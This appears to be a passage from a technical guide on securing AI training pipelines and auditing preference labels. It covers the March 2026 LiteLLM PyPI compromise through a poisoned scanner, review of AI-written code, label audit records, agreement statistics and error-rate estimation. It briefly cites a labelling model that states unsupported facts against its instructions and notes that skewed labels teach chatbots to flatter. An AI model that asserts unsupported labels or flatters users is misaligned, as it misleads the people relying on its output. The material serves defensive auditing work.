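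On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a package for connecting software to AI models, to PyPI. The attack had begun with Trivy, a widely used security scanner. LiteLLM's automated build system ran Trivy and always fetched its newest version. According to Datadog Security Labs, a group called TeamPCP had already compromised Trivy in a campaign that moved from one project to the next.

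Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* what went wrong on the company's side. Besides leaving the scanner unpinned, LiteLLM ran every stage of its build in one shared environment and kept long-lived passwords for publishing releases there. The compromised scanner could read those passwords, and the attackers used them to publish the malicious versions.

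The malware sent the passwords and keys it stole to a server that LiteLLM did not own but whose name resembled LiteLLM's. Anyone who installed LiteLLM that day without specifying a version could receive the malware. So could anyone who installed another package that loads LiteLLM, even if they didn't know it did. The victims included the labelling vendor Mercor.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more believable because PyPI received its first complaint 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload, and a 40-minute window would have closed before then. PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads before the quarantine, many of them probably by automated systems. It estimates from the usual download rate that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations did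 not pin a version.

The discovery owed a lot to luck. A bug made the malware start endless copies of itself until the machine crashed, according to Trend Micro's *Your AI Stack Just Handed Over Your Root Keys*. The software company FutureSearch was the first to report the release to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026). Without the bug, the malware might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

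LiteLLM reports evidence that the attackers bypassed its build system and uploaded the malicious code straight to PyPI. It also says it began signing its container images, which bundle the program with everything it needs to run, only after the attack. This contradicts Cesarano and Monperrus, who describe the case as a legitimate build system putting valid signatures on malicious code. Their general warning still holds, but the difference affects which controls would have worked here.

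| Control | Who applies it | Likely effect on this attack |
|---|---|---|
| Pinning the scanner to a known version by hash | LiteLLM | Keeps the compromised scanner out |
| Separate build environments and short-lived credentials | LiteLLM | Leaves the scanner no publishing password to steal |
| Comparing the download with the hash on PyPI | User | None, because PyPI's hash was of the malicious file |
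| A lock file made before 24 March | User | Stops it |
| A lock file updated during the attack | User | None, because it pins the malicious version |
| Waiting three days before installing new releases | User | Stops it, because PyPI removed the versions the same day |
| Requiring an attestation from LiteLLM's build system | Both | Stops it, if LiteLLM had been issuing them |
| Comparing the package with the public source code | User | Exposes it, because the malicious code was never in the public source |
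| A bill of materials | User | Does not stop it, but quickly finds affected systems |

Customers who ran LiteLLM's official container image were unaffected because its build pinned packages to fixed versions. LiteLLM has since started separating its build stages and replacing its publishing passwords with short-lived credentials. It also plans to wait before adopting new versions of the packages it uses.

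Waiting is probably the best protection for users who can do only one thing, but it has drawbacks. It delays urgent security fixes unless the developer makes an exception for them. It also works partly because other people do not wait. FutureSearch could hardly have reported a crash if everyone had waited three days, although security researchers scan new releases without installing them on real systems. An attacker can also outlast the waiting period by writing malware that does nothing for the first week.

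### Reviewing code that models write

The controls described so far can show who published a piece of code and whether it has changed, but not whether it does what it should. To check that, developers have traditionally relied on a second engineer to read each change before it is merged. Models now write much of the code, which makes this practice harder to sustain.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as summarised by the Russian technology site iXBT in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), reports that AI writes more than 75 percent of the lab's production code. The share of code changes that engineers handed over entirely to an AI agent rose from 7.5 percent in April to 11.9 percent in September. The other 88 percent or so needed a human contribution, and people check every change before release.

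The 88 percent figure measures who took part in writing the code, so it offers little reassurance about review. An engineer who steered an agent towards a solution is closer to a co-author than an independent reviewer. For the remaining 12 percent, the reviewer may be the first person to look at the code. The final human check is therefore the more important safeguard, and its value depends on how much time and attention people give it.

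Boonstra (2026), an engineer in Google Cloud's technology office, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that engineers submitted 30 percent more changes in the four weeks after they got access to Argon, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. If total review time stayed the same, each change would get 23 percent less.

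Pichai also said that engineers had to reverse a third fewer changes. This is encouraging, but engineers reverse a change when somebody notices a problem, and four weeks is a short time to notice one. For example, a script that swaps the columns for answers A and B would run without errors but flip every preference in the dataset, and the first sign of trouble might be a chatbot behaving strangely months later.

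Sign-off also has to record more now that AI agents write code. If an agent submits code through an engineer's account, the signature wrongly identifies the engineer as the author. A better attestation would list the model and version that wrote the code, the person who requested it and the person who approved it. The agent should have its own account, without permission to approve its own work or publish a release. LiteLLM's scanner caused damage because it had access to publishing passwords it didn't need, and a coding agent with the same access would create the same risk.

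Agents launch and monitor training runs as well as write code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents succeeded without help in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring runs and 35 percent of tasks that involved launching them. An approval process that covers only code would miss an agent that starts a run with the wrong version of the dataset, so the settings for each run need sign-off too.

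Models can take on some of the reviewing. *Lessons from building Sashiko, an agentic code review system* (Gushchin and Brewer, 2026) describes a system Google built to help the maintainers of the Linux operating system catch bugs. A reviewing model can read every line of every change, which people increasingly cannot. However, it may share blind spots with the model that wrote the code, especially if both come from the same company. Tests with known answers are a useful complement because they don't depend on anyone reading the code. For the filtering script, an engineer who had no part in writing it could prepare ten comparisons and work out the correct output by hand. Running the script on them would reveal swapped columns in seconds, however much code the model had written.

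## Running a labelling process that can be audited

An engineer can test a filtering script on ten comparisons with known results, but cannot check most labels this way. A developer that already knew the right answers would not need to buy the labels. An auditor therefore has to judge the process that produced the labels, which is possible only if the vendor kept evidence of that process from the start.

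### Instructions, pilot and training

The developer first has to decide whose judgement the labels should represent. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's researchers wanted annotators to stand in for the researchers themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* reports that they used 75 percent agreement with their own labels as a soft cut-off when choosing annotators. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which presents a large set of preference comparisons, told annotators to give their own opinions instead of following a rubric. Disagreement with the researchers is a mistake in the InstructGPT project but useful data in the other, so an auditor needs to know which kind of project it was to tell what counts as a wrong label.

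The instructions then define each label and explain how to settle hard cases, and every edition gets a version number. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) recommends a pilot in which experts or project managers label a small batch with as many awkward cases as possible. The intended annotators then try the same task. This second round matters because the people who wrote the instructions may be relying on knowledge they never wrote down. The pilot also shows how long each pair takes to label, and so what the full order should cost.

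Applicants take a paid qualification test, ideally on pairs that do not appear in the instructions. Klie and colleagues prefer such a test to crowd platforms' filters, such as a minimum share of accepted past work, which have no clear relation to quality. Applicants who pass receive training. A meta-analysis that Klie and colleagues cite found that more intensive training led to higher agreement among both experts and crowd workers.

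Annotators do the main labelling in batches, with a quality check after each. The developer changes the instructions only between batches, so every label can be matched to a known version of them. If the developer adds a rule in version 1.3 that a friendly but wrong answer should lose, and version 1.2 left this open, annotators may have to relabel the affected pairs from earlier batches.

### Overlap, gold items and adjudication

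The running example has no agreement figure because each pair gets only one label, and labelling every pair twice would double the cost of labelling. A cheaper design is to have a second annotator label 10,000 randomly chosen pairs, and a third label the pairs on which the first two disagree. If they disagree on 20 percent of these pairs, the developer buys 12,000 extra labels, or 12 percent more. The annotators should not know which pairs they share or see each other's choices.

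*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) gives some support for spreading extra labels across many items. Using three collections of emotion labels, it measured how well an item's existing labels predict how other annotators will label it. The first additional label improved the predictions between 2.6 and 3.1 times as much as the next one. With a fixed budget, covering more items worked better than adding more labels to fewer items in all 15 comparisons, although the paper warns against treating this as a rule for every project.

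Gold items are items with known answers, used to check each annotator's accuracy. If the vendor mixes 50 of them into each person's work, someone who clicks at random has about a 1 in 84,000 chance of getting 40 or more right. Fifty items are therefore plenty for catching people who do not read, but too few for ranking the rest, because an annotator who gets 45 right could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 79 to 96 percent.

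Easy gold items show whether an annotator is paying attention and has understood the task. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* built its gold items from quotes on which nearly everyone in a trial group had agreed, and people still failed 11.6 percent of the checks. But such items reveal little about an annotator's judgement on close calls, which are probably where most of the doubtful labels are.

Adjudication turns conflicting labels into a final one. In *Cheems* (2025), a Chinese preference-labelling project with 29 professional annotators, two people label independently and then discuss their differences using the written guidelines. Cases they cannot settle go to the delivery team, then the operations team, and finally the developers of the algorithm. This is thorough, but discussion raises the level of agreement, so any agreement figure has to come from the labels they gave beforehand. The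 procedure also lets the developers decide cases that the guidelines failed to cover according to their own preferences.

The vendor should therefore keep every raw label next to the adjudicated one. For this order that means about 112,000 short records, which would fit in a few dozen megabytes.

### A record for every label

The table gives a record that would let an auditor retrace a single label, with invented entries.

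| Field | Example entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Item hash | Fingerprint of the prompt and both answers, in the order shown | Confirming which texts the annotator compared |
| Raw label | "A slightly better", with a one-sentence reason | Recomputing agreement and the final label |
| Instruction version | 1.3 | Checking the label against the rules in force |
| Annotator | Code 037, the same in every batch | Finding that person's other labels |
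| Time | Opened 14:02:10, submitted 14:04:31 | Spotting rushed work and linking errors to events |
| Tool | Labelling interface, version 2.8 | Tracing software faults |
| Model assistance | None, or the model, version, prompt and suggestion, and whether the annotator saw it before choosing | Separating independent labels from assisted ones |
| Later changes | Changed to B on 9 April by reviewer 004, who gave the reason "misread tie rule" | Reviewing or undoing the correction |

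Existing systems log most of this. For every action, *GAZE* (2025), a system for reviewing video before it goes into training data, stores the time, the reviewer, the item's hash, the state before and after, and a reason code. *BioDivergence* (2026), a benchmark built from biomedical abstracts, keeps the prompt version, raw output and failed attempts for model-generated labels.

Suppose an auditor finds 600 reversed labels in the running example. If they all come from annotator 037, the problem is probably that person. If they come from 40 people who all used version 2.8 of the tool, the software probably swapped the answers on screen.

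The annotator's code also lets analysts account for each person's labelling habits, which affect all of that person's labels and so keep them from being independent. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for these habits raised the ideal number of raters from 9 to 20 on a dataset about toxic language. This correction is impossible if a vendor issues new codes for each batch.

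CNIL points out that a label attached to personal data is often personal data itself, so the person the data describe may have the right to see or correct it. The item hash helps the developer find every label that such a request covers.

Sending the developer a signed hash of the log every evening would stop the vendor from rewriting the log later, but the vendor could still enter false information before sending the hash. A log entry also can't prove that the annotator it names was the person at the keyboard.

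Details about who made each label, and how, often cannot be added afterwards. *VIDS* (Muthu and Shalen, 2026) proposes a standard for medical image datasets that records who made each annotation, their credentials, the tool they used, the date, and who reviewed it. Muthu and Shalen scored four widely used public datasets on five such items and found an average of 0.4 out of 5. The low score is unsurprising, since the datasets are older than the checklist and they did the scoring themselves. Their conversion of one of the four, a collection of chest scans, is more instructive. The original dataset had made its radiologists anonymous, so annotations in the new version could be attributed only to a "LIDC-IDRI Radiologist Panel".

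The converted dataset still passes all 21 of the standard's automatic checks, which require only a name or code for the annotator and either a date or a tool. Muthu and Shalen deliberately kept the requirements minimal, arguing that a sparse record at least makes the gap visible. But a buyer who looks only at the pass result won't see the gap.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. It is misleading because people who choose at random also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

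κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 comparisons, each picks answer A 70 percent of the time, and they agree on 80. By chance, they would both pick A with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 and both pick B with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so the expected chance agreement, p_e, is 0.58. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52, which means the annotators achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. If each had picked A half the time, p_e would be 0.50 and the same 80 matches would give a kappa of 0.60.

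Labelling tools should randomise which answer appears as A, and careful annotators would then pick A about half the time. A lean towards A as strong as 70 percent suggests that people favour the answer they read first or that the randomisation is broken. The sample of 100 comparisons is also small, so the true kappa could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.34 and 0.71. Klie and colleagues found that dataset authors often calculate agreement on too few items and frequently report the value without interpreting it.

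Kappa in this form needs the same two people to label every item. In the running example 100 annotators share pairs in changing combinations, and some pairs have three labels while others have two. Krippendorff's alpha can deal with this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected if somebody shuffled all the labels among the items. For the same 100 comparisons, D_o is 0.20. The pool holds 140 labels for A and 60 for B, so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × (140/200) × (60/199) = 0.42. Alpha is 0.53, almost the same as kappa.

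Alpha is also the better choice when labels are grades. On a six-grade scale like NVIDIA's, a common version of alpha squares the distance between two labels, so neighbouring grades count as a disagreement of 1 and opposite ends as 25. Ordinary kappa treats both disagreements the same.

### Weighting annotators by accuracy

A majority vote gives every annotator the same weight. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to annotators who are usually right.

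Suppose annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 vote A, B and B, and both answers were equally likely beforehand. If A is right, the first annotator was correct and the other two were wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is right, the probability of these votes is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. A therefore has an 80 percent chance of being right, 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), although B won the vote two to one.

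A program can also estimate the accuracies without gold items. It starts by treating the majority vote as the truth and measuring how often each annotator matches it. It then uses these accuracies to recalculate the probability of each answer, measures the annotators again against the new probabilities, and repeats until the estimates stop changing much. The full method estimates each annotator's error rates separately for each possible correct answer, so it can identify someone who does well when A is better but often picks A when B is better.

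None of this works with one label per pair. The method also assumes that each item has a right answer and that annotators make their mistakes independently. If three annotators with 70 percent accuracy independently choose A, the probability that A is right is 93 percent. If all three copied the same chatbot, and it is 70 percent accurate, the probability is still 70 percent. Worse, the program would rate these annotators as more accurate because they always agree, and would give their labels more weight. Gold items offer some protection because they measure accuracy against known answers instead of other annotators' labels.

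### Why agreement does not show correctness

Suppose annotators are told to choose the more helpful answer, but they all choose the longer one without saying so. Their agreement would be close to perfect, yet the developer would have paid for 100,000 labels that record which answer is longer instead of which is more helpful.

Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, describe this mistake in social science terms. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result and valid if it captures what it is supposed to capture. Agreement is evidence only of reliability. Their paper draws on 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, all based in North America. The interviews are too few to show how common each problem is, but several researchers admitted to aiming for high agreement because reviewers expect it, while knowing that it does not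 establish correctness.

Harvey and colleagues separate five causes of bad labels that can look identical in the data:

- Error: the annotator did not follow the instructions.
- Ambiguity: the instructions do not settle the case.
- Impossibility: the item lacks the necessary information, as when a user asks about a rash in a photo that the annotator cannot see.
- Subjectivity: the label depends on the annotator's values or beliefs.
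- Identity: the wrong kind of annotator did the work, such as a model in a study of human preferences.

Retraining or removing annotators helps with errors, and removing them also helps when they are the wrong kind of annotator for the task, but neither fixes unclear instructions or missing information. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers rejected, and refused to pay for, large amounts of work with low agreement between annotators, although the instructions or the data were more likely to be the cause. A "cannot tell" button is an easy way to distinguish items that are impossible to label from unclear instructions.

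Another useful check is to give annotators some of their own items again. People who contradict themselves were guessing or had no settled view. Those who give the same answer twice but differ from their colleagues probably hold a different opinion. In the running example, repeating 20 pairs for each annotator two weeks later would add 2 percent to the order. Only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in the main archive of language-processing research reported such a test.

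An auditor can also look for things that should not predict the labels but do. If a simple program given only the lengths of the two answers can predict most of the choices, the annotators may have been judging length. Or the longer answers may really have been better, so somebody still has to read a sample.

### Keeping disagreement

Voting makes a 3–2 split and a unanimous 5–0 look the same in the final file. This does little harm when the question is one of arithmetic, since the two dissenters were probably wrong. But when the question is which of two poems is better, a 3–2 split may be the most accurate description. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarises a growing body of research on representing such splits as proportions and training models on them.

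If the developer trains the reward model on all five labels from a 3–2 split, the scores for that pair fit best when A leads by 0.41, which gives A a 60 percent chance of being chosen. If the developer trains it only on the winning label, a bigger lead always fits better, so training pushes the model towards predicting A with certainty, even though two of the five annotators chose the other response.

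However, disagreement can be noise. Ghafouri and colleagues found that inconsistent answers lean in particular directions instead of cancelling out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer that preserved every split would also preserve this noise and might mistake it for diversity of values. The repeat test helps because it shows which dissenters hold to their view.

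*Skywork-Reward-V2* avoided the problem by prioritising objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarding those on which the annotator could not decide. This produces cleaner data but leaves the model with less guidance on contested questions, where it arguably needs more. A better default is to adjudicate questions of fact, keep annotators' differing labels on questions of taste or value, and record which treatment each item received. The developer still has to choose how its chatbot behaves when people disagree, however the labels are counted.

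### What published papers leave out

Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, examined how well researchers document their labelling. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from the main language-processing venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms such as "crowdworker". They then used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to record 26 categories of information about every annotation task from the full text of each paper. The survey covers 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

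To test the model, 12 people filled in the same form for 41 papers with 72 tasks. At least two people completed the form independently for each paper, then settled their differences, at an estimated labour cost of €6,300. The model's answers had an alpha of 0.606 against the settled answers, compared with 0.585 between pairs of people. That comparison favours the model because settled answers are less noisy than one person's first attempt. The model's alpha was still 0.602 against individual people's original answers, but those answers matched exactly 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.2 percent between two people.

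The model is therefore about as good as a person at a task that people find hard. The test papers were also probably easier than average, because the team dropped 20 of the 61 it first selected, for reasons such as failing to agree on how many tasks a paper contained.

The following percentages come from the audit's counts and show how many tasks reported each detail.

| Detail | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
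|---|---|---|
| Instructions complete enough to repeat the work | 20% | 40% |
| Any training of annotators | 13% | 21% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 18% | 26% |
| Whether annotators were paid | 37% | 63% |
| Total number of annotators | 49% | 68% |
| Number of labels per item | 69% | 63% |
| A measure of agreement | 34% | 42% |
| How the team resolved disagreements | 23% | 24% |

Some gaps are legitimate, since a task with one annotator per item has no agreement to report. The figure for instructions is rough because the human coders often disagreed about it (their alpha was 0.33). But the number of labels per item is a basic fact, and papers have become less likely to report it.

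Papers did much better on recruitment, which they described for 90 percent of tasks. The audit's figure of 86.5 percent for annotators' expertise is less impressive than it looks, because about 40 percent of all tasks count as "reported" on the basis that the model judged they needed no special expertise, whether or not the paper mentioned the annotators' background. Disagreement was kept as a set of proportions in only 14 tasks, and votes were weighted by reliability or expertise in five.

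The main language-processing conferences introduced a checklist in 2022 that asks authors about annotation. Reporting had been improving before then and improved more slowly afterwards, so the checklist had no obvious effect. Papers that use human judgements to evaluate models report less than papers that build datasets. Kunilovskaya and colleagues stress that a practice may have been followed even if the paper doesn't mention it. An auditor with access to a vendor's files could check whether it was, but a reader of the paper usually can't.

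### When models suggest the labels

Labelling data with a model is legitimate if the developer discloses it. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), a dataset about how AI agents use tools, is a good example because it states that language models produced its annotations and audits, and that none of their output counts as human validation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues want such disclosures to include the exact model and version, the prompts, the sampling settings and the validation method.

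Mixed cases, in which people label with help from a model, are harder to describe. The annotators for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for example, could consult a long list of chatbots under written rules. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* shows how much a model's suggestions can affect the labels people choose. Its main test used 200 quotes from community conversations in New York about COVID-19. Without help, a majority of annotators agreed with 40 percent of GPT-4's labels. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the figure rose to between 81 and 87 percent.

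Showing annotators a model's suggestions distorts the measurements later calculated from their labels. GPT-4's F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 when the researchers graded it against labels that its own suggestions had influenced. The number of quotes labelled with one theme, people basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The share of GPT-4's labels that all five annotators chose rose from 8 to 38 percent when the interface highlighted them in advance. Agreement between people who saw the same suggestion is not evidence of quality, even though this increase would look like a success in an ordinary quality report.

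Suggestions saved no time in that experiment, perhaps partly because annotators had to answer an extra question about them. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports that suggestions cut labelling time by 30.5 percent in a small test on a different task, identifying opinions about particular features of a product or service. Suggestions may save more time on tasks that require less interpretation.

A simple remedy is to show the suggestion only after the annotator has chosen. The annotators in *WhoSaidIt* (2026) worked this way, and the model still caught some labels they had missed. In a pilot for *SciPaths* (2026), annotators drafted their own answers before consulting a model, and agreement was similar with and without assistance. If the record keeps both the first and revised choices, an auditor can measure the model's influence directly.

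### When models do the labelling

When models label data without human involvement, the results can depend on which model the developer picks. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 models produce 13 million labels for 37 tasks from published social science. They tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos take more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones, and compared the conclusions with those from human labels. Even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31 percent of the time.

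A researcher could deliberately produce a false finding for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses where no real effect existed, by choosing among the models and a few rewordings of the prompt. An auditor should therefore ask for every model and prompt that the team tried, including those it abandoned. Under honest use, however, the wording of the prompt explained less than 1 percent of the variation in risk. Results close to the threshold of statistical significance were the most fragile.

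Baumann and colleagues treat the human labels as the truth, which overstates how reliable the labels are for some of these tasks, and the models they tested are now well behind the best. Better models still have some problems, though. In November 2026, Wang and Song (*When the Text Is Silent*, 2026) tested three current commercial models on short texts about people who shared a name with one of 995 celebrities. When a text contradicted what a model had learned about the celebrity, all three followed the text. When the text did not mention an occupation, GPT-5.6 Luna was instructed to answer that it could not determine one, but it gave the celebrity's occupation 17 percentage points more often for the celebrity's name than for an invented name.

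Of these unsupported labels, 98.6 percent were true of the celebrity, so a fact-checker would have passed them. Promising the model a bonus for specific answers made the problem worse. Replacing names with a placeholder eliminated the problem, as did a one-sentence reminder that the person might only share a celebrity's name. Both fixes had side effects when the model labelled gender. A gold set for a labelling model should therefore include items for which the right answer is "cannot tell".

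Adding a second model is a weaker check than adding a second person. In *TaP* (2025), models agreed with each other on more than 90 percent of preference comparisons, while people agreed on nearly 80 percent. Models may share blind spots, and they also share instructions. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) gave two models the same codebook for classifying political violence, and both tended to confuse assassinations with the category "other". The paper suggests that the cause may be a shared source, such as the codebook or the reference labels, in which case replacing either model would not help. A more independent check is to have people label a random sample without seeing the models' answers. In the tests by Baumann and colleagues, using 100 human labels and no model labels kept false findings to about 10 percent, though a sample that small will miss many real effects.

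## Finding and counting wrong labels

A buyer who doubts a delivery of labels has to estimate how many are wrong and find which ones, and these tasks need different methods. The estimate needs a random sample, so that a few hundred labels can fairly represent 100,000. Finding the errors needs a search that checks the most suspicious labels first. A random sample of 400 contains only a tiny fraction of the wrong labels, and a search that finds 500 errors doesn't show whether another 500 or another 10,000 remain.

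### Estimating the error rate

In the running example, the developer draws 400 of the 100,000 comparisons at random and has reviewers judge each label against the instructions that applied at the time. They reject 40, or 10 percent. The standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 400) = 0.015, so the 95 percent confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors either side, runs from about 7 to 13 percent. The order therefore probably contains between 7,000 and 13,000 wrong labels.

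The size of the dataset hardly affects the interval, so 400 reviews would give nearly the same interval for a million comparisons. Halving the interval takes four times as many reviews. The sample must be drawn from the whole order, because 400 labels from four annotators would mostly measure those four people's errors.

### Correcting for the reviewers' mistakes

The interval allows for luck in which labels were drawn, but not for reviewers who get things wrong. Suppose they catch a share s of the wrong labels and wrongly reject a share f of the right ones. If the true error rate is p, the rate they report is

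r = s × p + f × (1 − p), which gives p = (r − f) / (s − f).

If reviewers check 400 labels and reject 40 of them, the observed error rate is 10 percent. But reviewers also make mistakes. If they catch two thirds of wrong labels and wrongly reject 2 percent of right ones, the corrected rate is (0.10 − 0.02) / (0.667 − 0.02), or about 12.4 percent. That means roughly 50 of the 400 labels are wrong, and the 40 rejected labels include about 33 wrong ones and 7 right ones. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* derives this formula, which epidemiologists use to correct disease rates for imperfect tests.

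The result is sensitive to f, which is a problem for preference comparisons. A reviewer whose taste differs from the annotator's could easily reject 10 percent of good labels. The numerator would then be zero, and the 40 rejections would be consistent with an order that has no wrong labels.

The developer can estimate s and f by adding gold items, some with wrong labels, to the review, but these estimates are uncertain too. If the two-thirds figure came from 60 known errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be between 55 and 79 percent, and the corrected error rate between 10 and 15 percent, before accounting for sampling error. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that most of the standard intervals it tested treat s and f as known exactly. Intervals calculated that way are too narrow when s and f are estimates.

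The same formula works for AI reviewers. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates their catch and false-alarm rates from a set of items that people have labelled. When the AI is weak, s − f is small, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 20 percent of wrong labels and flags 5 percent of the whole order. The true error rate is 21 percent if it wrongly rejects 1 percent of right labels, but 12 percent if it wrongly rejects 3 percent. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found a catch rate of about 20 percent for an AI judge checking the work of customer-transaction agents, and the judge reported no defects at all in part of the data. A reported error rate of zero is therefore weak evidence that the labels are right unless somebody has measured the reviewer's catch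 rate on the same kind of material.

A weak AI reviewer can still make a human estimate more precise. Suppose people find 10 percent of the 400 sampled labels wrong, while the AI flags 8 percent of the sample and 9 percent of the full order. The sample was apparently a little cleaner than the order, so the 10 percent estimate should rise. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes a version of this correction that sets how much of the one-point difference to add. It adds almost none if the AI's flags have little to do with people's judgements.

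### Reaching an answer with fewer reviews

Auditors often look at the results as they come in and stop once the confidence interval seems narrow enough. This makes an ordinary 95 percent interval wrong more than 5 percent of the time, because its calculation assumes a sample size fixed in advance. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) presents a method, ATLAS, whose intervals stay valid no matter when the auditor stops.

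ATLAS also chooses what to review next. It divides the labels into groups, predicts each group's error rate e from the reviews so far, and picks groups in proportion to the number of unreviewed labels times √(e(1 − e)). If each group held one annotator's labels, an annotator with a predicted error rate of 50 percent would get about three and a half times as many reviews as one with 2 percent and the same number of unreviewed labels. ATLAS still picks a share of the reviews purely at random in case the predictions are bad, and it weights the results so that reviewing suspicious groups more often does not inflate the estimate.

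Lin and colleagues tested ATLAS on 33,403 records of wildlife in Kenya, aiming for a margin of error of ±2 percentage points. ATLAS typically needed 603 expert reviews, compared with 4,021 for an earlier method that is equally flexible about when to stop. A fixed sample would need 1,481 reviews under the usual approximation, or 4,154 under a bound that assumes almost nothing about the data. The errors in these records were strongly clustered by camera station, which helps a method like ATLAS that targets groups. On two of the other three datasets, a fixed sample under the usual approximation needed fewer reviews than ATLAS.

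They also show why an error rate alone can mislead. Landowners in such schemes may be paid according to a biodiversity score. The score was 8.16 with the submitted labels and 4.94 after experts corrected them. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the list, while confusing two common antelopes barely changes the score. The direction of errors also matters in the preference data used to train chatbots. Random mistakes partly cancel out, but the same number of mistakes in favour of the more flattering answer teaches the chatbot to flatter.

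### Confident learning

A developer can find individual errors by training a model on the labels and looking for examples where it confidently predicts a different label from the one given. The best-known method is confident learning, which Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) set out in *Confident Learning*. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used it to flag suspicious labels in ten widely used test sets, then had people review those labels. They estimated an average error rate of 3.3 percent.

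The developer first splits the data into parts and trains the model several times, leaving out a different part each time. Every item then gets a prediction from a model that was not trained on its label. The table shows eight invented comparisons with the model's probability for each answer.

| Pair | Label | Probability of A | Probability of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.95 | 0.05 | Counted as A |
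| 2 | A | 0.85 | 0.15 | Counted as A |
| 3 | A | 0.60 | 0.40 | Not counted |
| 4 | A | 0.20 | 0.80 | Counted as B: suspect |
| 5 | B | 0.20 | 0.80 | Counted as B |
| 6 | B | 0.30 | 0.70 | Counted as B |
| 7 | B | 0.55 | 0.45 | Not counted |
| 8 | B | 0.75 | 0.25 | Counted as A: suspect |

Each answer's threshold is the model's average probability for that answer across the pairs labeled with it. For A this is (0.95 + 0.85 + 0.60 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.65, and for B it is (0.80 + 0.70 + 0.45 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.55. A pair counts as A if its probability of A is at least 0.65, and as B if its probability of B is at least 0.55. If a pair reached both thresholds, it would count as the answer with the higher probability.

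Pairs 4 and 8 count as the opposite of their labels, so they go to a reviewer. The model also rates the opposite label as more likely for pair 7, but not by enough to reach the threshold. A rule that flagged every disagreement between model and label would have sent pair 7 to a reviewer too. The thresholds also adjust for a model that is generally less confident in one answer than the other.

The method's weakness is that the model learns from the labels it is supposed to check. If most annotators choose the longer answer regardless of quality, the model will learn to do the same and won't flag their choices as errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports this problem in a collection of scanned documents whose categories had never been properly defined. The same kinds of page were consistently given the same wrong labels, so models trained on the collection predicted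 those labels with high confidence.

### Comparing the answers of many models

An alternative is to use models that were not trained on the labels. Exam designers have long known that when weak students get a question "right" and strong students get it "wrong", the answer key may be mistaken. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) applies this idea to labels, with models as the students.

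They describe the probability that a model of ability θ gives the answer on the label as

P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b)),

where σ is the same S-shaped function that turns reward scores into probabilities. The four parameters describe the item. Its difficulty, b, is the ability at which the curve is halfway between its two ends, and a sets how steeply the curve changes there. The floor, c, is where very weak models end up, often by guessing. The ceiling, d, is where extremely strong models end up. For a hard item with a correct label the ceiling should be close to 1, since a good enough model would get there eventually.

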